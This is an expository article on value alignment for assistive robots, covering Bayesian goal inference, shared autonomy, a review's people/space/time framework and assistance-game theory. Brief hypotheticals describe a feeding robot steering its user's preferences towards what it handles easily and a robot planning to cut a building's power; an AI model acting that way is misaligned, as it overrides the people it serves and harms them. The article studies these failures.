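# Value alignment for physical assistive robots: how people, environment and timing make human goals ambiguous

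## What an assistive robot has to find out

An assistive robot helps a person reach their own goals. Examples include wheelchairs that steer themselves through a crowded room, arms that bring food to the mouth of someone who cannot lift a fork, and household machines that load a dishwasher for their owner. The robot works out its own movements, while the person chooses the goal but rarely states it in full. The robot has to infer the rest from a few pushes on a joystick, a short request or other sensor data, and the same evidence often fits several goals.

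*Helping People Through Space and Time* (Newman, Aronson and colleagues, 2022), a review of the field, defines an assistive robot as "autonomous in action but subordinate in goal". A white cane also serves its owner's goal, but it has no control over its own actions. In this scheme, traditional robots control both their actions and their goals. A welding arm in a car factory, for instance, works towards an end that engineers programmed in advance, and nobody standing beside it can change that end by wanting something else. The definition describes a way of looking at robots more than a class of them, since almost any robot helps somebody.

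### Goals, preferences and alignment

A goal is a state of the world that the person wants to reach, such as having a piece of melon in their mouth. A preference concerns how the person wants to get there, or which of several acceptable end states they like best. Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues (2026), in *Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition*, give the example of someone who tells a robot that they want oatmeal for breakfast. The robot now knows the goal, but not whether to use milk or water, which toppings to prepare, or in what order to do things. The line between the two is not sharp, since milk is part of the goal for a person who cannot stand oatmeal made with water, but the robot needs to know both to make a good breakfast.

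Value alignment means making the robot pursue what the person wants. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) formally defines this problem as an assistance game, a model in which the person and the robot share one reward that only the person knows at the start. A robot that watches someone in the morning may learn that the person wants coffee, but, as Hadfield-Menell and colleagues put it, "we don't want the robot to want coffee". The robot should keep one fixed objective, to do well by the person, and treat the person's wish for coffee as information about how to do that.

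*Assistive value alignment using in-situ naturalistic human behaviors*, Newman's 2024 doctoral thesis, distinguishes assistive value alignment from alignment in general. Alignment requires only that the robot's objectives and the person's agree, so either side's objectives could change to produce the agreement. Suppose that a feeding robot spears bread more reliably than melon, and offers bread so persistently that its user stops asking for melon. The two now agree, but the robot has not assisted the user. Assistive value alignment rules this out by requiring the robot to identify the person's preference and carry it out. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues build the same condition into their model, where the robot's payoff is by definition the human's reward, which never changes. Real people's wishes are less stable, and Newman and colleagues point out that a robot that acts ahead of commands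 may influence what its user does later. It is then no longer obvious who sets the goal.

The obstacle for an assistive robot is goal ambiguity, which arises when the robot's observations fit more than one goal or when it is unclear whose goal counts. Newman's thesis names three components of any assistive system: the people involved, the environment and the timing of actions. Newman expects that identifying these components will help researchers find and resolve ambiguities.

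### A meal with friends

Newman and colleagues give the example of a person with a spinal cord injury who is out at a restaurant with friends and eats with the help of a robot arm. This person, the diner from here on, sets the goal of getting food from the plate to her mouth. In several of the studies they review, users steer an arm with seven degrees of freedom using a joystick that has only two. Each push on the joystick therefore gives the robot little information, so the robot can help by guessing what the diner wants and taking over part of the work.

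Robot arms that help people eat already exist, but they mostly haven't reached restaurants. In 2024, six people with motor impairments used one to feed themselves a meal in a cafeteria, an office or a conference room, according to the University of Washington's *assistive feeding robot gets tested outside the lab* (2025). In *Robot-Assisted Social Dining as a White Glove Service*, Kashyap, Morkute and Alves-Oliveira (2026) describe public dining with these robots as largely unexplored, and they asked six people with disabilities to imagine eating out with a robot's help. One of them, for whom the evening matters as much as the food, often doesn't eat when she is out with friends and takes her food home.

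### How watching changes a belief

A diner has a piece of melon on the left of her plate and a piece of bread on the right. The robot does not know which one she wants. It keeps a belief, which is a probability for each possible goal, and starts with 0.5 for each.

The robot then updates its belief by Bayes' rule after each push on the joystick. It multiplies its current probability for each goal by the likelihood (how probable this push would be if the diner had that goal), then rescales the results so that they add up to 1. Current shared-autonomy systems, in which a person's input and the robot's own planning control one arm at the same time, still use this rule. *Legible Shared Autonomy* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) applies it to a fixed set of objects the user might reach for. *Assisting for Open-Ended Tasks* (Fu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) applies it to household tasks such as opening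 an oven.

The fork starts near the edge of the table. From there, the paths to the two items both lead forward at first, then diverge. All numbers in the data table are illustrative.

| What the diner does | Likelihood if she wants melon | Likelihood if she wants bread | Belief in melon afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | – | – | 0.50 |
| Pushes forward | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| Pushes left | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
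| Pushes left again | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.94 |

Although the forward push is very probable under both goals, the robot learns nothing from it because the two probabilities are equal. For the first leftward push, multiplying each goal's prior probability by the likelihood of the push gives 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.40 for melon and 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10 for bread, so the probability of melon rises to 0.40 / 0.50 = 0.8. The second push gives 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 for melon and 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04 for bread, which raises the probability of melon to 0.64 / 0.68, or about 0.94. Each leftward push multiplies the odds of melon by four, because the update depends only on the ratio of the two likelihoods, 0.8 / 0.2.

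This treats the second push as new evidence. If the diner has just left the stick where it was, that gives the second push too much weight, and a robot that reads the stick many times a second could become nearly certain within a moment without good reason.

The likelihoods usually come from an assumption about how people act. *Goal Inference Improves Objective and Perceived Performance in Human-Robot Collaboration* (2018) models a person as someone who tends to move closer to the goal but does so imperfectly. The rationality index, β, measures how reliably the person does this. At β = 0, every action is equally likely whatever the goal; as β grows, the modelled person almost always takes the best action. Suppose the diner can push the stick only left or right, and a push towards the wanted item is worth one unit of reward more than a push away from it. The probability of the better push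 is then e^β / (e^β + 1). A β of about 1.4 gives the 0.8 in the table, a β of 3 gives 0.95, and a β of 0 gives 0.5, in which case the robot learns nothing from the push. How strongly the same push counts as evidence therefore depends on the β the robot's designer has assumed.

### Changing the table, the moment and the company

If the bread is instead directly in front of the melon, in line with the fork, every push towards one is also a push towards the other. The likelihoods are equal at each step, so after ten pushes the robot's belief that the diner wants melon is still 0.5. The robot can't tell which one the diner wants until the fork reaches the bread and the diner either stops or goes around it, and by then there is little work left for the robot to take over. Liu and colleagues describe the same geometry with a tissue and a cup, and show that it also confuses the person. When the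 arm starts to help, its motion fits both objects, so the user can't tell which one the robot has inferred and keeps a hand on the joystick to be safe.

With the original plate, the robot's error rate depends on how long it waits before committing to an item. If it commits after the forward push, it will fetch the wrong item half the time. If it waits for one leftward push, it will be wrong one time in five, and after two, about one time in seventeen. But the diner has to steer while the robot waits, and she is using the robot to avoid steering. Liu and colleagues have their robot take over gradually. It leaves the user's share of control at its normal level while its confidence is below a threshold, set at 0.6 in their illustration. Above the threshold, it takes a growing share, provided that the arm is also getting close to the goal. The diner's share would therefore stay at its normal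 level with a belief of 0.5, and the confidence term would be halfway to its maximum at 0.8.

In the last variation, a friend across the table also wants the one remaining piece of melon. The diner's pushes are the same, and the robot's belief that she wants melon climbs to 0.94 as before. If the friend says aloud that she wants the melon too, the robot may be practically certain of both goals, but it still doesn't know who should get the melon. That depends on the friend's role. Newman and colleagues distinguish a target of assistance, whose goals the robot is there to serve, from an interactant, whom the robot must treat properly (for example, by not hitting her with the fork) but whose goals it does not serve. If the friend is an interactant, the diner gets the melon. If both are targets, the robot has to serve two conflicting goals.

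### What more watching can settle

With the melon on the left and the bread on the right, the ambiguity lasts only until the two goals call for different actions. The robot can then tell from the diner's next push which one she wants. Ghose and colleagues call a state where the goals diverge in this way a critical decision point, and measure it by how much the predicted next actions differ between goals. On one common measure, the total variation distance, which runs from 0 to 1, the two predictions in the table differ by 0.6 at the critical decision point and by 0 on the stretch before it. Many everyday tasks start with a long stretch where the difference is 0. Pancakes and muffins, for example, both begin with mixing batter. Waiting is enough to resolve this kind of ambiguity as long as the diner does not change her mind halfway, and Ghose and colleagues assume that people do not.

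Other ambiguities remain however long the robot watches, and end only when something in the situation changes. The items in line come close to this, because watching reveals which one the diner wants too late to be useful. Somebody could move the bread, or the robot could shift the fork to one side so that the two items lie in different directions and the diner's next push has to favour one of them. Ghose and colleagues similarly have their robot steer the interaction towards decision points, and *Active Intent Disambiguation for Shared Control Robots* (2020) describes assistance designed to draw more informative commands from the user.

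The robot can instead ask the person what they want. This works for preferences that joystick movements can't reveal, such as wanting milk with oatmeal. But a string of follow-up questions burdens the person, as Ghose and colleagues note, and some disabilities make answering hard. At a restaurant, questions can also interrupt a conversation. Kashyap and colleagues' participants wanted the robot to communicate as little as possible, and one thought a beep would be enough.

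Sometimes the robot misinterprets what it sees, and more data of the same kind can make matters worse. *Customized Handling of Unintended Interface Operation in Assistive Robots* (2020) separates the command a person intends from the command they execute, which may differ when the person has limited hand control. Suppose that the diner's hand often slips, so that the true likelihoods of a leftward push are 0.6 and 0.4. Two such pushes justify a belief of about 0.69 in melon. A robot that keeps using 0.8 and 0.2 will compute a belief of 0.94 and act on it.

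A goal missing from the robot's list causes a similar problem. If the diner wants the water glass, which stands to the left of the plate, and the robot has only melon and bread on its list, her leftward pushes will drive its belief in melon towards 1, because Bayes' rule divides all the probability among the listed goals. Fu and colleagues stress that the true goal must be among the candidates. Their system uses a language model to generate new candidates as the scene changes, and returns full control to the user when the user's inputs match none of the candidates.

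The friend who wants the last piece of melon presents a conflict that may remain even when the robot knows what both people want. Finding out more is still useful, because some conflicts are only apparent. The friend may just want a taste. One of Kashyap and colleagues' participants imagined settling this herself by telling the robot to pass her plate across so that her companion could take some. If both people want the whole piece and the robot serves both, either the designer has to set a priority beforehand or the people at the table have to set one. Newman and colleagues know of no general technical solution, but ask designers at least to list whom the robot is meant to assist and to reason openly about where those people's goals conflict.

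Even one person's goals can conflict. Newman mentions motorcyclists who say they want to stay safe and then ride without a helmet. An interview with such a rider and a recording of the ride would support different goals, and both could be accurate. Goals can also conflict between people. Two members of a household may have firm and incompatible views on how to load the dishwasher, and even a robot with perfect information about both views would still have to load it one way or the other.

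## What a review of two hundred studies found: people, environment and timing

Newman and colleagues arrived at people, space and time by sorting published research. They picked 74 papers by hand from the 2016 to 2020 meetings of the Human-Robot Interaction conference and used software to extract keywords from them. A search of the Web of Science database with those keywords returned about 1,500 papers. They refined the keywords using these results and searched again on 29 January 2021, which also returned about 1,500. They then dropped papers from venues with fewer than two relevant documents, and papers more than five years old with ten or fewer citations, which left about 465. Reading titles and abstracts cut the number to 313, and a further check left the 200 or more papers that they classified.

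Newman and colleagues sorted the studies without pooling their results, so the review can show what kinds of robots researchers have built and which design choices recur in fields whose researchers rarely talk to each other, but not how often robots misread people. To be included, a paper had to involve an assistive interaction with a user and a system that can act. This rule mainly excluded work on building robots and improving their perception, and probably also some research on recognising what a person is doing. Newman alone read and sorted the papers, and the published method includes no check on whether a second reader would have sorted them the same way.

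To describe such different studies in common terms, Newman and colleagues write the state of an interaction, which they call the mutual state, as s_m = (s_r, s_u, s_e), where s_r, s_u and s_e are the states of the robot, the user and the environment. The robot and the user both take actions that change the mutual state. They share the user's goal, g, and the task is complete when they reach a mutual state in which g is true. At the restaurant, s_r includes the position of the arm, s_u includes the diner's posture and what she has noticed, and s_e includes the plate and the food.

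This notation has no term for the robot's belief about g. It describes a robot that serves the user's goal, but not how the robot learned that goal. Newman and colleagues therefore discuss people, space and time as design choices with trade-offs, and say little about how each choice affects what the robot can infer. Adding a belief to the notation makes those effects visible.

### People

The people component concerns anyone present besides the main user. A designer can have the robot ignore them, which is sometimes sensible. For example, an emergency robot may skip the usual courtesies to reach its patient quickly. Otherwise the robot treats them as interactants or as more people to assist. It can also mix the roles. At a dinner table, it might serve both the diner and the companion in the next seat, but only avoid collisions with everyone further down.

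Roles are harder to assign in a classroom. If a robot teaches half the class so that the teacher has fewer pupils to handle, it serves the teacher. The pupils are then interactants, and whether they like learning from a robot does not directly affect its goal. Newman and colleagues contrast this with a school robot that children could approach when they wanted, which gave them more say in what they learned and how fast. Roles are also hard to assign between therapists and patients. The researchers think a full analysis would count both parties as targets whose goals "often align but are not identical".

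Suppose a therapist has prescribed twenty repetitions of an arm exercise, and the patient slows down after twelve. A robot that serves the therapist should probably encourage the patient to continue, while one that serves the patient should perhaps stop the exercise. As with the last piece of melon, knowing what each person wants doesn't determine whose wish the robot should follow.

Newman and colleagues treat this mainly as an ethical problem, which gets worse when one party has more power than the other. It is also a problem of inference, because people who are not targets of assistance can give the robot commands. In one of their examples, a remote expert operates a robot to point out parts of a machine to a repairer on site, and only the repairer is a target. If the robot took every command as evidence of its operator's own goal, it would learn about the expert instead of the repairer.

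A robot with more targets needs more sensing and planning to balance their goals. Its designers also have to show that it helped each person, which Newman and colleagues consider "nearly impossible" when the diner and her companions want conflicting things. With a simpler robot, the user does the balancing herself, which gives her more control over the goal but requires more input from her.

### Space, in two senses

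In the review, space means the part of the mutual state that the robot changes. A robot could help a diner reach the same goal in three ways. It could shine a light on a morsel that is easy to pick up, which acts on her mind. It could guide her hand to the morsel, which acts on her body. Or it could pick up the morsel and feed it to her, which acts on the environment.

When a robot acts on the environment, users have to do little, so this kind of help suits people who can't do a task or would rather not spend time on it. Moving a person's body leaves that person little agency, and designers typically do it only for people who can do very little of the task themselves. Walkers and exoskeletons are milder forms of this help that add to abilities a person already has. Help aimed at the mind still leaves the physical work to the user, so a headset that displays the quickest route for tidying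 a room doesn't help someone who can't bend down.

This choice makes the kind of help a person wants ambiguous. Newman and colleagues describe a robot for visually impaired people who are doing a tangram, a puzzle made of flat shapes. The robot works out which pieces could go next and guides the person's hand to one of them. A robot arm could presumably just finish the puzzle, which would be better help if the person wants a finished puzzle, but no help if they want to solve it themselves. In the notation, "the puzzle is finished" is a condition on s_e alone, while "I have solved the puzzle" is also a condition on s_u. The person reaches for the same piece either way, so the robot can't tell which goal they have by watching their hand. Newman and colleagues say that the choice affects a user's sense of agency and has to fit the user's abilities, but they don't treat it as something the robot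 might have to infer.

These categories overlap because almost any help saves someone some thought. Newman and colleagues count collision avoidance as help for the mind because it frees the user from watching the robot, and they list shared control under both mind and environment.

The other sense of space appears in the 2024 thesis, where Newman introduces the component as "the space (or environment) in which the interaction takes place". The chapter on the review then returns to the part of the world that the robot acts on. Goal ambiguity depends on both. When the bread is in front of the melon, the position of the food makes the diner's pushes uninformative, whether the robot means to help with a light or with a fork. *3D Instruction Ambiguity Detection* (2026) catalogues similar cases for verbal instructions. "The cup" doesn't identify a particular cup in a room with several, and "to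 the left of" depends on where the observer stands, so an instruction can be clear in one room and useless in another. But the layout won't show whether someone wants a puzzle solved for them. Both senses apply when a robot moves the bread aside, because it acts on the environment and so changes what it can learn from the diner's next push.

### Time

Reactive assistance waits for an explicit command, such as a button press for food or a foot movement that signals a dressing robot to put on the shoe. Proactive assistance comes before any command, as when a robot reaches for the water because it predicts that the diner will be thirsty after eating. In simultaneous assistance, the person and the robot act at the same time, as when they carry a table together or share control of an arm.

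Reactive robots give the user control and can work with simple models, but they take up the user's attention and may require a lot of training. Proactive robots save that effort but may act on a bad prediction, and an unexpected movement can be uncomfortable or dangerous. With simultaneous assistance, the user is too busy to give precise commands, though the robot detects its mistakes quickly. Designers can also combine these approaches. A smoothie-making robot by Huang and Mutlu (2016) moves towards the fruit it predicts the customer will choose, then waits for the order before grasping anything, so a wrong guess wastes only a short arm movement.

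Timing determines both how much evidence the robot has when it acts and what that evidence means. A reactive robot that brings food when the diner presses a button still has to infer which food she wants. A proactive robot also has to interpret silence. A diner who hasn't asked for water may not be thirsty, or she may want water but be in the middle of a story. When the person and the robot act at the same time, the person's movements are partly responses to the robot's. A push to the left could mean that the diner wants the melon, or that she is correcting an arm that was drifting right. These interpretations go a step beyond Newman and colleagues, who discuss timing mostly in terms of effort, control and safety.

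An experiment without a robot isolates the question of when to help. In *How Users Perceive Mixed-Initiative AI*, Luo, Caetano and colleagues (2026) had 66 people solve sliding-block puzzles on a computer, with a budget that shrank with time and with every use of help. In one mode, participants pressed a button to have the program make some moves. In the other, the program stepped in after a period of inactivity whose length they had chosen beforehand. Performance was similar, but people who used the timer thought better of the AI. The program always knew the goal, which was to free the red car, and could compute the shortest solution. The only uncertainty was whether a pause meant that the player was stuck or just thinking, and players settled that in advance by setting the timer. So people may welcome help they didn't ask for when they have set its timing themselves. The study doesn't show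 whether they would feel the same about physical help, such as a robot bringing a fork to their face.

The three time categories also overlap, because reactive and proactive describe the robot's action relative to a command, whereas simultaneous describes it relative to the user's action. A joystick-controlled arm can be both reactive and simultaneous, and Newman and colleagues cite the same 2015 joystick study by Javdani and colleagues under both headings. Proactivity also comes in degrees. Newman and colleagues never claimed that their list was complete, and *Assistance Without Interruption* (2026) proposes a further category, non-intrusive assistance, in which the robot treats the person's plan as fixed and helps without a request and without disrupting the person's work. The review's definitions already cover this as proactive, or as simultaneous if the robot and the person act at the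 same time, but the proposal adds a condition on how the help affects the person, which timing alone doesn't capture.

### From naming an ambiguity to resolving it

Newman expects that naming the components will help researchers both "identify and resolve ambiguities", which goes further than the review does. The corresponding passage in the review is about how being clear about people's roles helps researchers tell robots apart ("disambiguate otherwise similar systems") and choose suitable evaluations.

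The claim that these components help designers identify ambiguities is plausible. A designer who applied them to the restaurant robot would have to ask whether the friend's request counts, whether the diner wants to be fed or to have her hand steadied, and what her silence means, all of which would be easy to forget. But Newman doesn't test whether designers who use the components find more ambiguities than designers who don't, and the components have gaps. The review defines the people component as covering only additional people, which leaves out a lone diner whose hand slips on the joystick and the motorcyclist without a helmet. A goal missing from the robot's list doesn't obviously belong under any of the three components.

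Newman's later chapters offer methods for resolving ambiguities, based on recordings and corrections, but these methods infer what one person wants. Newman leaves conflicts between people, such as the one over the melon, to future work.

A classification can help resolve ambiguity if its categories correspond to remedies. *AmbiK* (2025), a dataset of ambiguous kitchen tasks, uses three such categories: human preferences, common-sense knowledge and safety. A good system should always ask about preferences, since people's tastes vary and are hard to predict. It should ask about the other two about as often as a person would, though an obvious question is more forgivable when safety is at stake. The dataset doesn't separate confusion about places from confusion about objects, because the robot needs a clarification in both cases. Sorting by source, as Newman and colleagues do, would separate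 them.

Sun, Weber and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty, Vagueness, and Ambiguity in Human-Robot Interaction*, also try to match problems with solutions. A robot told to fetch a toy car from under the table is uncertain if it can't see the car, and should move to get a better view. If it is told to pick up "the apple" from a table with several apples, the instruction is ambiguous, and a better view won't show which apple the speaker meant. "Clean this table thoroughly" is vague because thorough cleaning has no clear threshold. Sun and colleagues complain that roboticists use these words interchangeably. They reserve "ambiguity" for words and symbols with several meanings, so they would probably call the robot uncertain when a forward push could be aimed at either the melon or the bread. The friend's competing claim to the melon fits none of their categories, since the robot may have understood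 everyone perfectly.

*Rethinking Safety for Generalist Robots* (Sinha, Dixit and colleagues, 2026) classifies misalignment by where it shows up in the robot. In reasoning misalignment, the plan is wrong, as when a robot works out how to cut a building's power outside scheduled maintenance. In action misalignment, the robot executes a sound plan badly, as when it picks up a bag of chips as intended but crushes them. The third category is a mismatch between reasoning and action, where the robot produces a sensible plan and does something else, or does the right thing for the wrong reasons.

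This division is separate from the one into people, space and time. A feeding robot that wrongly concludes that the diner wants bread has made a reasoning error, whether the cause was the layout of the plate or a command from her friend. If it correctly settles on melon but pushes the fork in too fast, the error is in the action, though knowing more about her preferences might have prevented it. However, if the robot plans to fetch melon and its arm fetches bread, knowing more about the diner would not help. Resolving every goal ambiguity would therefore not guarantee an aligned robot. Assistive value alignment concerns only the people the robot serves, whereas Sinha and colleagues also count violations of societal values as misalignment. Their taxonomy rests on hypothetical examples and does not show how common each failure is.

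### Research after January 2021

The review's search came just before large language models spread through robotics. In *How Do We Research Human-Robot Interaction*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) found 86 studies that used such models in robots and tested them with people. The field has grown quickly since 2021. *Vision-Language-Action Models for Robotics* (2025) surveys models that turn camera images and a written or spoken instruction directly into the commands that move the robot.

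These systems can fit the review's categories. "Pass me something sweet" is an explicit command, like a button press, so a robot that obeys it is reactive. But the command is much more ambiguous than a button press, because its meaning depends on what is on the table and what people have just been talking about. A model that turns instructions directly into movement does not need to keep a list of goals with a probability for each. Without one, it may be hard to tell whether the robot was uncertain or which other goals it had considered.

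Newman and colleagues did not sort their studies by who took part. A later review, *Physically Assistive Robots* (Nanavati, Ranganeni and Cakmak, 2023), screened 1,981 papers and kept 87 user studies of robots that physically help people with disabilities. Half of the 87 had no participants with disabilities. Only 14 included a formative study, done before the design is settled to learn what the system should do. Nearly all of those formative studies involved disabled people, but most tests of finished systems did not. This matters for goal inference because likelihoods estimated from people with full control of their hands could make a robot overconfident about the goal of a diner whose hand slips.

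## Theory: what one person's actions can reveal

Assistance games, unlike the notation in Newman and colleagues' review, include the robot's belief about the user's goal. Researchers can therefore use them to calculate how much the robot learns from a single action. That amount depends on what the robot assumes about the person. Some robots assume people act as they would if no robot were there, while others assume people choose their actions partly to make their goals clear.

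### The assistance game

At each moment of an assistance game, the world is in a state s, such as the positions of the fork and the food. The person chooses an action from one set, A_H, and the robot chooses from another, A_R. The next state depends on both actions and sometimes on chance. A parameter, θ, represents the person's goal. Both players know the initial probability of each θ, but only the person knows which one is true.

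After each step, both players receive the same reward, R(s, a_H, a_R; θ), and both try to maximize the total. A discount factor, γ, between 0 and 1 makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.9, a bite of melon two steps from now is worth 0.81 of a bite now. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that the robot can play as well as possible while tracking only the current state and its belief about θ.

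*A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance* (Fern, Natarajan and colleagues, 2014) describes an earlier version of the game. One of its assistants watched a computer user click through folders and offered shortcuts to the folder it predicted the user wanted. The paper treats the user as part of the environment, with a fixed rule that gives the probability of each action for each state and goal. A user modeled this way can't change how they act to help the assistant understand. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues made the person a player, which gives her a reason to act in ways that teach the assistant.

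In their example, a staple is worth 0.51 to someone and a paperclip 0.49. She can make two items while the robot watches, and the robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. She would make two staples if she were alone, worth 1.02. But a robot that takes this at face value learns only that she prefers staples, perhaps by a lot, so it makes 90 staples, worth 45.9 to her. If she instead makes one of each, she gives up 0.02, but the robot infers that she is indifferent and makes 50 of each, worth 50. Acting as she would alone is therefore a mistake when a robot is learning from her.

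### Predicting a person who makes mistakes

The robot computes its likelihoods with the noisily rational model, in which the probability of an action a is proportional to e^(βQ(s, a; θ)), where Q is the total reward the person can expect after taking that action. β is the rationality index from the joystick example, so a higher β means the person more reliably chooses the best action. If several actions are equally good, the model gives them equal probability, however large β is.

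Assuming that a person is more rational doesn't always help a robot learn from her. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues simulated a person who demonstrated a route on a grid, and varied how rational the robot expected her to be. The robot did best when it expected her to be moderately rational. When it expected random movement, it learned nothing from the route. When it expected a perfect route, it also had trouble, because many goals had the same perfect route.

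### Why robots use approximations

Solving an assistance game exactly means planning for every way future actions could change the robot's belief. Fern and colleagues proved that their version is PSPACE-complete even if nothing in the environment happens by chance. Nobody knows a fast general method for PSPACE-complete problems. Their proof uses unusual cases in which the person's actions reveal almost nothing about the goal until it is too late to help, so everyday cases may be easier.

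Treating the person as a player also makes planning harder, because the planner must consider what she would do under every possible goal. With five actions and ten goals, there are almost ten million combinations for a single step. Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018), in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, removed this exponential factor by using the fact that the person already knows the goal. Their method still requires planning over beliefs, which is too slow for most robots to do while they work. Most earlier studies had used about ten goals or fewer, but Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, used approximate methods to handle far more. They trained an assistant for building houses in the video game Minecraft, where there are more than 10^400 possible houses.

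QMDP, an approximation that takes less computation, assumes that the robot will be certain of the goal after the current step. For each action, the robot calculates how well things would go under each goal if it knew that goal from then on. It averages these values, weighted by its belief, and takes the action with the highest average. A robot that plans this way won't ask the diner a question if asking carries any penalty, because it expects to know the answer after the current step anyway.

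A QMDP assistant can still avoid ruling out likely goals. *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning* (2024) compares QMDP with an assistant that picks one goal at random, in proportion to its belief, and pursues it. In puzzles with doors, keys and gems, the random assistant sometimes made another likely goal unreachable, while the QMDP assistant kept both goals reachable. But in one puzzle where the inferences were wrong, the QMDP assistant failed and the random assistant sometimes helped.

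### The inference ceiling

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, looked for games in which the assumption behind QMDP is true, so that one action fully reveals the person's goal. They found that this can't happen with a common kind of robot, the literal robot, which infers the goal by assuming that people act as if they were alone.

In their example, a person and a robot build a shape from four blocks. Two blocks are already stacked. The person adds the third and the robot adds the fourth. She wants either a wide shape, which needs both remaining blocks at the side, or a tall shape, which needs one at the side and one on top. Each block earns one point if it fits the shape she wants and loses one if it doesn't. For her first move, only a side block earns a point if she wants the wide shape, but either placement does if she wants the tall one.

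Suppose she wants the wide shape and puts her block at the side. The literal robot reasons that someone who wants the wide shape would always do this, while someone who wants the tall shape would do it half the time. The action therefore favors the wide shape by only a factor of two.

The general case works the same way. Let b be the robot's belief in the true goal before the action, which leaves 1 − b for a single rival. Suppose that k actions are equally good for the true goal, and that m actions, including those k, are equally good for the rival. A perfectly rational person acting alone would choose any one of the k actions with probability 1/k under the true goal and 1/m under the rival. Bayes' rule then gives the robot's new belief in the true goal:

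(b/k) / (b/k + (1 − b)/m) = mb / (mb + k(1 − b))

This is below 1 whenever the robot was initially uncertain. If k = m, the belief stays at b, as it did when the diner pushed the joystick forward.

In the block example, k = 1 and m = 2, so the ceiling is 2b/(1 + b). A robot that starts with a belief of 0.5 in the wide shape reaches 0.67 and helps correctly. One that starts at 0.2 reaches only 0.33, so it puts the last block on top and builds the tall shape. The dividing line is a starting belief of one third, which rises to exactly one half. A less rational builder can't raise the robot's belief any further, because her mistakes make a side block less typical of someone who wants the wide shape.

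If the builder instead puts her block on top, the robot becomes certain that she wants the tall shape and finishes it with a side block. So if the robot's initial belief is below one third, both of her moves lead to the tall shape. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac describe such a robot as incorrigible in the short term. In an earlier thesis on the same problem, *One Step to Alignment*, Lazarski (2026) explains corrigible as "responsive to correction".

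The result depends on the builder making so few choices. If the builder made several similar ones, each side block would double the odds of the wide shape, and three would raise the robot's belief in it from 0.2 to 0.67. The example also leaves out moves such as placing a block far from the others. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac exclude these because a rational builder would hardly ever make them under either goal, and a robot that saw one would typically lose confidence and stop. A real builder might well remove the robot's block, so the ceiling matters most when the robot acts early and its action is hard to undo.

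### A robot that expects people to be informative

The literal robot goes wrong because it assumes that the builder ignores it. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac replace it with a pragmatic robot, which assumes that people choose actions with the robot's reaction in mind. A person who does this is pedagogic, meaning that she teaches the robot. The pragmatic robot works out what to expect of her in four steps. The numbers below follow from Lazarski and Fernández Fisac's formulas for a starting belief of 0.2 in the wide shape.

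1. The robot imagines a builder who acts as if alone. She puts her block at the side if she wants the wide shape, and chooses either place with equal probability if she wants the tall one.
2. It then imagines a literal robot watching her. After a side block, this imagined robot has a belief of 0.33 in the wide shape, so it usually puts its own block on top. But it is also noisily rational, and with a β of 1 it chooses the side 34% of the time. After a top block it is certain of the tall shape, and makes the mistake of adding another top block only 12% of the time.
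3. Next it imagines a builder who anticipates that literal robot. If she wants the wide shape, a side block earns 0.68 points on average and a top block loses 0.24, so she chooses the side. If she wants the tall shape, a side block earns 1.32 and a top block earns 1.76, so she chooses the top.
4. The real robot interprets the real builder as if she were the one in step 3. It takes a side block to mean the wide shape and a top block to mean the tall one.

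Someone who wants the tall shape now does better to start on top, because that makes her goal certain to the literal robot, while starting at the side could lead it to guess wrong. Once the robot expects her to start on top, it can take a side block to mean only the wide shape. In the limit of a perfectly rational builder, its belief that she wants the wide shape rises to 1 from any starting value above 0.

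The builder has a reason to prefer one move over the other only because the imagined literal robot in step 2 is noisy. If it always took its best action, it would build the tall shape whatever she did. Her reason weakens as the noise shrinks. If the robot's β is 10 instead of 1, the better move is worth only about 0.0025 points more than the other, and she would have to be extraordinarily sensitive to small differences in points to act on that.

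Fisac, Gates and colleagues (2017), in *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment*, had already combined people who teach through their actions with robots that interpret those actions pragmatically. They looked for an equilibrium, where the person's way of choosing and the robot's way of interpreting fit each other, instead of stopping after four steps. In their simulated kitchen, a cook wants soup, but the robot starts out believing that she wants salad. On her second turn she waits. A literal robot learns too little from this and makes the wrong dish. A pragmatic robot reasons that someone who wanted salad would have added spinach by now, and switches to soup. The cook acts the same way in both cases, so the outcomes differ only because the robots interpret her pause differently.

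With four recipes and a β of 5, the pragmatic pair cooked the right dish 97% of the time, compared with 46% for a literal robot and a cook who ignored what the robot was inferring. With a β of 1, the figures were 29% and 24%. These results were calculated for simulated cooks who behave exactly as the robot's model predicts, so they show how much pragmatic reasoning could help if the model were right.

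### When one action is enough

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac proved that the four steps produce the best possible teamwork if two conditions hold. First, none of the teaching person's best actions for one goal can also be a best action for another. Second, the pair must be able to earn as much while she signals her goal as they would if the robot had known it from the start. The block example meets both conditions, because a top block is as good a start to the tall shape as a side block. Checking the conditions takes little computation, so a robot could do it before deciding how to interpret someone.

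The first condition fails whenever there are more goals than available actions. A single push on a joystick that only moves left or right can't identify which of three foods a diner wants, however well the diner and the robot reason about each other. If two goals share a best action, the person's action can still narrow down the possible goals, but Lazarski and Fernández Fisac leave that case to future work. A robot could then wait for another action, ask, or steer towards a state where the goals have different best actions, as Ghose and colleagues propose.

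In the office supplies example, the person gives up 0.02 by making one of each to signal her tastes. This is well worth it, but the pair still earn slightly less than they would if the robot already knew her tastes. The proof doesn't cover games where signalling involves a sacrifice, although teaching may still be the best choice in them. Similarly, a diner could swerve early to show that she wants the melon behind the bread, but this would make her path longer.

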